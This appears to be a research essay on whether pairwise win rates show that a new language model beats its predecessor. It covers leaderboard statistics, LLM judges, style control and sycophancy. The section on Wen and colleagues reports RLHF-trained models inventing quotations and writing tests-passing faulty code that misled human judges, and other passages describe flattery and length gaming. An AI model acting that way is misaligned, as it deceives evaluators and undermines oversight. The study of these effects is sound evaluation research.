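Version 2 beats version 1 on coding and writing, for a win rate of 67%. Version 3 beats version 2 on coding and factual questions, also for 67%. Each win rate corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, so Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds to get 4 to 1 and predicts that version 3 will beat version 1 in 80% of comparisons. When the two are compared directly, version 3 wins only on coding, for a win rate of 33%. The judges prefer the oldest version to the newest, even though each release beat its predecessor. More votes would not correct the prediction, because the error isn't due to chance. If the evaluator fitted Bradley–Terry to equal numbers of votes from all three pairings, it would give every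 version the same strength and predict a 50% win rate in each pairing.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in the preferences of LLM judges. They used the instructions from AlpacaEval, an automated test, and showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders. On single instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle 4–8% of the time, most often when the three competing models were closely matched. The rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo was 21–23%, and its choices depended heavily on which answer came first.

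With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found no cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) in the overall win rates of 20 models, but the sizes of some leads were inconsistent. As a competitor, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. Small discrepancies like this were enough to reorder models of similar strength. When the researchers ranked the models by their win rates against one common opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same position whichever opponent was used.

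Bakshi and colleagues compared direct results with Bradley–Terry predictions in 1.8 million Arena votes. They found that votes between versions of the same model, such as a new model and its predecessor, were more lopsided than the ratings predicted. Based on the ratings, yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of the 229 votes between the two that weren't ties. They attribute this to similar models differing in only a few details, so voters judge them on those details. The same improvement counts for less against an unrelated model, which differs in many other ways.

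On average, one version's lead over another was 1.37 times what the ratings predicted, measured in log-odds. At that ratio, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. The estimate drops to 1.19 if ties count as half a win, and the newer dataset alone is too small to confirm the effect for versions. Still, a direct win rate over a predecessor probably overstates how much the new model has improved against other developers' models.

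### How few votes can change first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched leaderboards for a small set of votes whose removal would change which model came first. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models and dropped the most influential ones. They then refitted the ratings to confirm that the order had changed, so the reversals they found are real, though the search can miss other fragile rankings.

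| Leaderboard | Judge | Votes dropped | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | LLM | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

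The top two models in this Chatbot Arena dataset were the November 2023 and January 2024 previews of GPT-4 Turbo, a model and its successor. The second-ranked preview had lost two votes to much weaker models, and removing those two votes moved it into first place.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. But it included only six models, and the result also depends on how close the top two are. When the researchers removed the runner-up from the Chatbot Arena data, the number of votes they had to drop to change the leader rose from 2 to 38. In professional basketball, dropping 17 of 109,892 games changed the top-rated team.

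This test upsets a ranking much more easily than ordinary sampling noise would, because it removes the votes that matter most to the result. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of Chatbot Arena votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the other leaderboards, the leader never changed. The two-vote reversal is good evidence that the top two models were nearly tied, but it doesn't imply that a wide lead would be equally fragile. For a direct comparison between two models, a reader can run the same check by subtraction. Reversing a result of 55 to 45 means removing 11 of the winner's votes, while reversing 550 to 450 means removing 101.

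### Ranking methods and early stopping

The choice of ranking algorithm can also change a leaderboard. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared four algorithms on about 245,000 Arena votes. For sets of three models in which A beat B and B beat C, it measured how often each algorithm ranked them in that order. Bradley–Terry did so 77% of the time, Elo 68%, Glicko (a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is) 57%, and a method based on random walks 51%.

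However, Elo and Glicko predicted new results better than Bradley–Terry, which overrated GPT-4 Turbo after its long run of wins. Daynauth and colleagues still advise against Elo, because its rankings shifted with the order of the votes and with a setting that controls how far each vote moves a rating. They recommend Glicko for large datasets in which some models have far fewer votes than others, as newly released models usually do. On a smaller dataset with evenly spread comparisons, all four algorithms largely agreed with plain win rates.

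An evaluator who checks the confidence interval after every vote, and stops as soon as it excludes 50%, will often find a lead between two equally popular models, because each check is another opportunity for a lead to appear by chance. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that allows constant checking and works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets on the new model. If the bets assume a 60% win rate, each win increases the stake by 20% and each loss reduces it by 20%. When the new model has no real lead, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop there and declare the new model the winner. A second stake backs the other model in the same way.

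The method further reduces the number of votes needed by favouring prompts on which an LLM predicts that people will have a clear preference. It then corrects for this selection, so that the result still applies to the original prompt mix. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ranked models accurately with about 7–22% of the full number of comparisons. However, they aimed to find which model is ahead, and a test that stops as soon as the winner is clear may give only a rough estimate of the margin.

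### Not zero, large, and important

A lead that is not zero may still be small. With 20,000 independent votes, a 51% win rate excludes an even split but is a lead of only 7 rating points. To claim that a lead is large, the evaluator should choose a threshold before seeing the votes and check that the whole confidence interval lies above it. With a threshold of 60%, a 70% win rate from 100 independent votes just passes, since its interval runs from 61% to 79%.

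*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets its thresholds in advance and compares two samples from the same model as a control. In a win-rate test, the evaluator would enter the predecessor against itself under two names. The result should be close to 50%, and anything else would point to a fault in the procedure. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) show such a fault in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*. They ranked three "models" that gave purely random answers, and the pairwise ranking consistently favoured one of them because it had taken part in more comparisons.

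A confidence interval can't show whether a lead matters, because that depends on why evaluators preferred the new model's responses. A 52% win rate whose extra wins came from avoiding dangerous medical advice could be more important than a 70% win rate whose extra wins came from friendlier greetings.

To check that a lead is real and large, a reader needs the numbers of wins, losses and ties, and the numbers of different people and prompts behind them. The evaluator should also give an interval that allows for repeated votes, explain how it decided when to stop collecting votes, and disclose how many versions of the model it tested before choosing one to report. If the win rate comes from ratings instead of direct votes, the evaluator should say so. A developer could report all this in a few lines. It might say that people preferred the new model in 550 direct comparisons and the old one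 in 450, with 420 ties left out. It might add that the votes came from 600 people and 900 prompts, that the 95% interval for the win rate was 51% to 59% after resampling by person, and that it had fixed the number of comparisons in advance and tested no other version.

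## Whether evaluators choose the correct answer

A lead in win rate too large to be chance may still be unrelated to accuracy. Testing whether judges pick correct answers requires questions with an answer key that the judges do not see. Remeli and Hardt ran such a test with LLM judges and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

### Rankings made without the answer key

Remeli and Hardt started from five benchmarks with known answers. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so that each model had to write out its answer, and dropped questions that make no sense without options. Depending on the benchmark, 10 to 27 models answered the questions. An LLM judge then saw two answers to the same question and picked the one it judged more likely to be correct. It gave about 5,000 to 115,000 verdicts per benchmark. They fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to the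 verdicts and compared it with the ranking by accuracy.

They also tried the more obvious method of having the judge mark one answer at a time as right or wrong, again without the answer key.

The table shows how often each method put two models in the wrong order. A random ranking would get about half of the pairs wrong. The judge here is gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. (Some of the percentages follow from correlations in the paper's appendix.)

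| Benchmark | Models | Wrong order, comparing answers | Wrong order, grading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 12 | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 10 | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 13 | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 20% or 21.8% | 38.2% |

On the first four benchmarks, comparisons nearly reproduced the accuracy ranking. This is the best recent evidence that win rates show capability. Adjusting for answer length, formatting and the judge's bias toward its own model family changed the rankings very little.

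SimpleQA was the only benchmark where comparing answers worked better than grading them. The evaluator, gpt-oss-20b, answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly, fewer than any model it was ranking, but its comparisons still put about four in five pairs in the right order.

With this judge, SimpleQA is also an exception to Remeli and Hardt's headline result, that the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is consistently above 0.9 (1 means identical order). The appendix gives a different measure, Kendall's correlation, as 0.56, which means that 12 of the 55 pairs of models were in the wrong order. (The 20% in the main text corresponds to 11 pairs.) With 11 models and 12 pairs out of order, the Spearman correlation can't be higher than 0.89.

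Other judges varied widely on the same questions. OpenAI's o3, which could answer 59% of them correctly, misordered only 9% of pairs by comparison. Microsoft's Phi-4 misordered 42% and Google's Gemma 3 27B 38%, not much better than a random ranking. So a judge can sometimes rank models correctly on questions it can't answer, but an evaluator without an answer key can't tell whether the ranking is correct.

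### When both answers are right or both are wrong

In most of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. Remeli and Hardt fitted the ranking again on those comparisons alone, and the share of misordered pairs, averaged over the benchmarks, rose only from about 10% to 16%. The model that was more accurate overall still tended to win these comparisons, so the verdicts were not just noise.

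The likely reason is that accurate models are also better in other ways that a judge can see, such as stopping when the answer is complete. Some models go on to repeat the last sentence, or invent a new question and answer that too. Remeli and Hardt call this "echo" and found it in 65% of answers on BBH.

In a test of whether echo affected the verdicts, o3 judged 500 pairs of BBH answers that were free of it and chose the first answer 65% of the time. Echo was then added to one answer by pasting the question and answer onto the end three more times. o3 chose the first answer 29% of the time when that answer had the echo, and 81% of the time when the second answer had it.

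That is a swing of 52 points. Among the 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the swing was only 7 points, which could easily be chance. The judge seems to have relied on repetition only when it couldn't choose by correctness.

This makes the result less reassuring for comparisons between a new model and its predecessor. Echo is a fault of weak models, with rates ranging from 97.8% for a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to zero for GPT-4o. Echo helps a judge tell bad models from good ones, but two recent flagships from the same developer will probably both stop when they should. When their answers are equally correct, the judge would then have to choose on some other basis, which may be unrelated to accuracy.

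### From a whole ranking to one close pair

Even when a judge ranks models well overall, most of its errors may be between models of similar ability, such as a new model and its predecessor. On MMLU-Pro, the judge put four of the 66 possible pairs of 12 models in the wrong order. If all four were pairs of neighbours in the ranking, it got more than a third of the 11 neighbouring pairs wrong.

Remeli and Hardt also excluded the hardest cases. Whenever two models were within one percentage point in accuracy, they removed one of them, so that differences in rank would reflect real differences in accuracy. On GSM8K, where this had removed the most models, they tested putting them back. This increased the number of models from 27 to 41 and the share of misordered pairs from 7.4% to about 9%. But most of the added pairs were still far apart in accuracy, so this average doesn't show how often the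 judge misordered the close ones.

For a single pair of models, some arithmetic shows how much of a win rate accuracy can explain. Suppose that judges have no leaning towards either model apart from correctness. Then

win rate = 50% + g × (r − 50%)

where g is the new model's accuracy minus the old one's, and r is how often judges choose the correct answer when only one of the two is correct.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) gives recent values of r for LLM judges on hard problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2 wrote the candidate solutions, and smaller models from the same developers judged them. The judges' majority vote was correct 78% to 92% of the time, depending on the problems and which model wrote the solutions. Each contest was between two solutions by the same model, so big differences in style are unlikely to have helped the judges. Judges have improved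 a great deal since *JudgeBench* (2024), a collection of difficult pairs labelled by correctness, on which GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing.

If r is 85%, a new model that is five points more accurate than its predecessor would win 51.75% of comparisons. To win 70%, it would have to be 57 points more accurate, or 40 points if the judges never made a mistake. Even with perfect judges, Sonnet 4.6 would have to be 18 points more accurate than Opus 4.5 to reach the 59% win rate that Anthropic reported, but Opus was level or slightly ahead on the two coding benchmarks.

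A slight preference for the new model's answers can raise its win rate more than a gain in accuracy does. If the two models are equally correct on 60% of prompts, and judges choose the new one 55% of the time on those, its win rate rises by three points, compared with less than two from the five-point gain in accuracy.

When answers are simply right or wrong, a large win rate over a good predecessor must mostly reflect something other than correctness, so it doesn't imply a similarly large gain in accuracy. The other improvements may well be valuable, because a correct answer can be badly explained and much of the work people give to a model isn't simply right or wrong.

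### Judging correctness and stating a preference

Remeli and Hardt asked their judges which answer was more likely to be correct. Most published win rates come from asking judges which answer is better, and a judge can recognise the correct answer without preferring it.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 separate qualities such as clarity, correctness and detail. They then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each quality in its overall choice. The weights differed from judge to judge, but each judge's weights were stable when the researchers re-estimated them from different data. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Remeli and Hardt also used this model as a judge, and it misordered only 6% of pairs on MMLU-Pro when they asked it about correctness.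 It might rank the models quite differently if asked which answers it liked.

Judges also disagreed about which answer was correct. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on about 86% of the separate qualities, but only 66% of the time on whether the final answer was correct. Some of their disagreement is therefore about facts, and a clearer instruction won't remove it.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is always the worse one. Fifty judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, worse than chance. Using some human labels, they could sometimes recover a better verdict from a judge's internal activity, so a judge that chose the wrong answer did not always lack the information to choose the right one.

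The wording of the question may also help explain why Remeli and Hardt's results look so much better than those of Feuer and colleagues, whose judge stated an overall preference and penalised factual errors only lightly. But that judge was also an older model working on more open-ended questions, and neither team had the same judge assess the same answers under both instructions.

### Human judges and confident errors

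*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how well people spot errors, which none of these experiments did, though it used models that are now several generations old. One group of crowdworkers checked answers for ten kinds of error, and a different group rated the same answers from 1 to 5. The raters were told to use whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine how happy they would be with each answer.

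Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors lowered them much less. Ratings from people who had checked for errors first reflected those errors more closely, so the instructions affect human judges as well.

In a second experiment, the researchers secretly told the models to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

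| Tone of the answers | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers found the fewest errors in them. A developer relying on the crowdworkers' figures would have concluded that a more confident tone made the model more accurate.

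The researchers' own figures are rough, since they checked only about 60 answers in each tone and were not neutral. The cautious answers were also shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Still, the researchers' estimate of a twofold difference in the true error rate would have to be badly wrong for the pattern to reverse. The experiment measured ratings and error reports instead of votes between two answers, so it can't be used to estimate r for human voters.

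There is little newer evidence on people's votes. *SciArena* (2025) describes a site where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature. The site's own creators reviewed 133 votes and considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a check of 50 conversations, which found only 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained an error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most errors. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens, but it suggests that voters in ordinary conversations often have no facts to check.

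### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing a model with its successor. The researchers compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model training that produced InstructGPT, and asked people to judge whether the answers were correct.

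In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could write and run their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more when they judged correctly. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

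| Task, and what the training rewarded | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: a prediction of Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories: a prediction of people's verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

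Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three models. After training, the models invented more convincing quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests the students wrote. A developer who relied on the participants' approval would have reported that all three models had improved.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) re-examined the code for the story task and found that it cut every story to a small fraction of its usual length before passing it to the model. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right.

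Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Arena votes with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason step by step. When Llama 3.1 and the reward model both had the full story, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the shortened stories, accuracy barely improved, though it did not fall as it had when they reran the original set-up. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, but the older model may have contributed too.

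Wen and colleagues replied, in the version of the critique posted on the online forum LessWrong, that many developers also shorten texts during training. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Their original paper mentioned neither choice.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training on human votes makes models more misleading. It does not affect the results from the human judges, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part. Participants who had the story in front of them and money at stake accepted 70% of one trained model's wrong answers. The critique also weakens the programming result less. The code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

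### What would settle the question for a new model

A developer could find out how much of a lead comes from correctness by including prompts with known answers in its usual comparisons. Judges would vote as they normally do, without seeing the key. The developer would then sort the votes by which model had been right. An invented example with 1,000 comparisons shows what this could reveal:

| Which answers were correct | Comparisons | Wins for the new model |
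|---|---|---|
| Only the new model's | 120 | 108 (90%) |
| Only the old model's | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Both or neither | 800 | 480 (60%) |

The new model won 61% of the comparisons and was four points more accurate. But judges chose the correct answer 90% of the time when it came from the new model and only 70% of the time when it came from the old one. They also favoured the new model when both answers were correct or both were wrong. If they had chosen correct answers 80% of the time whichever model wrote them, and had otherwise chosen evenly, the new model would have won just over 51%. So about ten of the 11 points by which its win rate exceeded 50% come from something other than accuracy.

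The developer could also ask each judge, at random, either which answer they prefer or which is more likely to be correct. If the new model leads by much more on preference, judges like it for reasons other than perceived correctness. If it leads equally on both questions, the developer still needs the answer key, because a confident tone can make a wrong answer look correct.

Many prompts have no answer key. For those, the nearest substitute is to have experts check, without a tight time limit, a random sample of the comparisons between the new model and its predecessor. The Berkeley students checked early Arena votes this way.

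## How much of a lead comes from length, formatting and flattery

If accuracy explains only a small part of a lead, much of the rest may come from how the new model presents its answers. Longer answers tend to win. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers a leaderboard based on votes that users of the company's chat application cast during ordinary conversations. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the rival answer won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, found that the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. The share was 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long.

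These figures don't show that voters like length for its own sake, because better models may happen to write more, and a longer answer may contain something the voter needed. Leaderboards try to account for the first possibility by adjusting their ratings, but the second is much harder to account for.

### Style control, step by step

Style control is a statistical adjustment that estimates what ratings would be if answers did not differ in length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced it to Arena in August 2024, when the research group LMSYS still ran the site. The method adds four features of each answer to the Bradley–Terry model: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. For each feature f, the analyst first works out the relative difference between answers A and B:

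relative difference = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Dividing by the sum makes the gap between 20 and 40 tokens count for far more than the gap between 500 and 520. The analyst then rescales the differences so that one unit is one standard deviation across all comparisons. If z stands for the rescaled difference, the adjusted model is

probability that A beats B = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

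The θ terms are still the two models' strengths, and each γ is the weight of one feature. The analyst fits the strengths and weights together, then calculates an adjusted win rate by keeping the strengths and setting every z to zero, as if the two answers had looked alike.

Suppose a new model beats its predecessor 60% of the time. In log-odds, the scale on which the formula adds things up, that is 0.405. The new model's answers have 600 tokens and the old one's have 400, a relative difference of 0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.25, then z is 0.8 for length. Suppose also that the new model is one standard deviation ahead in lists, headers and bold text. With the weights that LMSYS estimated in 2024, the sum looks like this:

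| Feature | z | Weight | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | 0.249 | 0.199 |
| Lists | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Headers | 1.0 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Bold text | 1.0 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Total | | | 0.273 |

Subtracting 0.273 from 0.405 leaves 0.132, which corresponds to a win rate of 53%. This reduces the lead from 70 rating points to 23, and most of the reduction comes from length.

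An analyst usually can't estimate the weights well from one pair of models. If the new model's answers were always longer by the same proportion, the analyst couldn't tell from the votes how much of its lead came from length and how much from other advantages. A leaderboard has many models whose answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, so in many of its comparisons the weaker model gave the longer answer.

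Even then, the separate weights are hard to interpret, because long answers also tend to have more lists and headings. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

The weights also vary between groups of voters and models. On Arena they stayed fairly stable over time, according to LMArena (2025). In the second round of votes that Huang, Wang and colleagues collected in October 2026, the weight was 0.394 for length and 0.222 for lists. With those weights, the adjusted win rate in the example would be 44% instead of 60%, which would put the old model ahead. These later estimates are rough because they rest on about 1,100 votes. But a developer who borrows another site's weights could misjudge which of its own models people would prefer.

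### What style control changed on Arena

In 2024, style control left ChatGPT-4o in first place but changed several other models' ranks considerably. Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, below OpenAI's older flagship, GPT-4 Turbo, which rose from 11th to 9th. These models are now obsolete, but the last pair shows that style control can reverse a newer model's lead over an older one.

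Style control has been the default on Arena's main leaderboard since May 2025. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, and publishes a single version of its coding, image and video leaderboards. In August 2025, the search leaderboard went back to showing ordinary ratings by default because style affected votes differently there, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025).

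In an experiment by Huang, Wang and colleagues, style control erased one assistant's lead. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same NVIDIA base model, and people compared the results blind with the assistant NVIDIA had made from it. In the second round, NVIDIA's assistant led the one trained by GPT-6 Astra by 93 points, equivalent to a 63% win rate. With style control, NVIDIA's assistant was 7 points behind, which is effectively a tie.

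### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The idea of adjusting for style in this way came from work on LLM judges. In the automated test AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of its own answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a developer could easily exploit this judge by changing the prompt. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

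They corrected for this by predicting the judge's choices from three terms:

probability that the judge prefers the model = σ(model + length + instruction)

The model term is a difference in strength, as in Bradley–Terry. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off as that difference grows. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline. Dubois and colleagues fitted all three terms to the judge's recorded choices, then set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over the 805 instructions. The result estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

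With this correction, the detailed answers won 51.6% of the time and the concise ones 41.9%. The correction also changed the order of some models. A Mistral model that Snorkel had fine-tuned had been ahead of Claude 3 Opus, 34.9% to 29.0%, with answers nearly twice as long. After the correction, Claude was ahead, 40.4% to 30.0%.

Across 38 models, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The closer match suggests that the corrected judge was a better substitute for human voters. But Arena did not yet adjust its ratings for style, and its voters may themselves have preferred longer answers. Dubois and colleagues called Arena a "silver standard" for a similar reason.

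The correction could also be gamed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where it had done well. A simple regression then attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the length term reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the original figure.

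### Flattery and substance on HUMAINE

Flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025, is harder to count than bold text. For *The State of HUMAINE* (2026), Prolific had an LLM score features of each conversation, including how well the answer achieved the user's goal ("substance"), how sycophantic it was and how verbose it was. Prolific then tested how well each feature predicted the winner in 49,383 votes on 51 models.

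It reported the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is how much an advantage multiplies the odds of winning (wins divided by losses). If two answers would otherwise have an even chance, an odds ratio of 1.28 gives the answer with the advantage 1.28 wins for every loss, a win rate of 56%. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio below 1 means the feature is associated with losing. Each ratio in the table is for an advantage of one standard deviation.

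| Feature | All votes pooled | Model strength held fixed | Win rate from an even start, strength fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The pooled figures ignore which models wrote the answers. If the models that flatter more also tend to be better in other ways, a pooled analysis will attribute to flattery some wins that came from those other qualities. To avoid this, Prolific added a Bradley–Terry strength for each model to the analysis and tested whether the more flattering answer did better than the two models' strengths would predict. This adjustment reduced the estimated effect of flattery by about 60%.

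Prolific attributes the part it removed to "weak models that happen to be sycophantic", but weak models lose more often, so their sycophancy would make flattery look less successful in the pooled votes. Since the pooled ratio is the larger one, the more sycophantic models must have been winning more often for other reasons.

Prolific also rebuilt its ranking without the advantages that models gained from sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. Prolific says this is because models that rely on flattery were already near the bottom, which is also hard to reconcile with the odds ratios. More likely, the ranking barely changed because the effects are small. One standard deviation of extra sycophancy adds only about three points to a win rate, and two models' average sycophancy will usually differ by less than one standard deviation.

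An adjustment that small can still reorder close competitors. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 5th to 10th in the rebuilt ranking and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 9th to 6th. Flattery that increased in every model at once would also not show up in a ranking.

The LLM measured substance and flattery only roughly, and errors in a score generally push its odds ratio towards 1. If the LLM was worse at recognising flattery than substance, the true gap between their effects is smaller than the gap between 1.12 and 1.28. Another reason for caution is that Prolific sells access to human participants, so it benefits from the conclusion that they vote mostly for substance.

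The line between substance and style was also partly Prolific's choice. Prolific counted "genuine engagement" as part of quality, and its odds ratio was 1.31, slightly higher than that of substance. Someone who takes the taste view could reasonably count it as style.

The result for length seems to contradict the votes on Arena, Scale AI's leaderboard and RSI Arena. Different participants and models may explain some of this. The measure may matter too, because an LLM that scores verbosity might not mark down a long answer that needed its length. Prolific found that long answers won when they were more complete and lost when they were padded, a difference that a token count doesn't capture.

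### When longer answers are better answers

The main objection to adjustments such as style control is that they can remove real improvement. Suppose a new model's instructions include a step that its predecessor left out, which adds 50 tokens to each answer. Style control will count those tokens against the new model, because the regression includes the length of an answer but not its content. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, giving the example of an answer that is both longer and better because it explains its reasoning step by step.

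*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tested whether adjusted rankings are closer to capability, using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's blind-comparison site. One adjustment accounted for formatting alone. A fuller one, which also accounted for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, moved 36 of 116 models by ten or more places.

They then compared each ranking with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. For the 38 models that also appear in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the fuller adjustment. On graduate-level science questions, the correlations were 0.75, 0.74 and 0.66. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they tried. None of the drops was large enough to rule out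 chance, so the adjustments may not have made the rankings worse, but there was no sign that they helped.

The benchmark comparison did not cover the largest changes in rank. When Zilinskas and colleagues switched on style control on the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 fell from 2nd to 28th. Neither model was among the 38 in the comparison, though many people would find the ranking with style control more believable.

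Another of their findings supports the objection. An extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers, but by only 6.3% among longer ones. We would expect this if length helps mainly by supplying missing content, because a very short answer is more likely to have left something out. But voters who simply liked the look of a long answer might show the same pattern if they stopped noticing length beyond a certain point.

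In Huang, Wang and colleagues' experiment, each agent received the votes on its model after the first round and had three more days to improve it. The agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained a model whose median answer was 61 tokens, or about 45 words. The median answer of that model's successor was 508 tokens. The successor closed 305 points of the gap to NVIDIA's assistant before adjustment and 172 with style control. Style control removed the other 133 points, but 45-word answers must often have been incomplete, so the successor probably earned some of those points by giving more complete answers.

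The benchmarks don't show how much of that gain was real. Across the ten agents, changes in benchmark scores had no clear relationship with changes in human ratings (a correlation of −0.19). Ten agents are too few to establish much, and a benchmark whose answers are single letters or numbers gives no credit for a fuller explanation.

### Style that the adjustment leaves in

An adjustment can also remove too little, since it covers only the features that someone thought to measure. When Arena added emojis and tone to the usual four features in 2025, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Answers with a very positive tone won 64% of the time against neutral ones. A rating adjusted only for the usual four features would have counted that advantage as part of a model's strength.

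Scale AI found that answers that took longer to load had an advantage, and suggested that users took the delay as a sign of careful thought. When it controlled for loading time, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash narrowed. In the French votes, varied vocabulary, which style control normally ignores, had the strongest positive association with winning. An increase of one standard deviation in vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that varied vocabulary might reflect content, because a more specific answer uses more technical terms.

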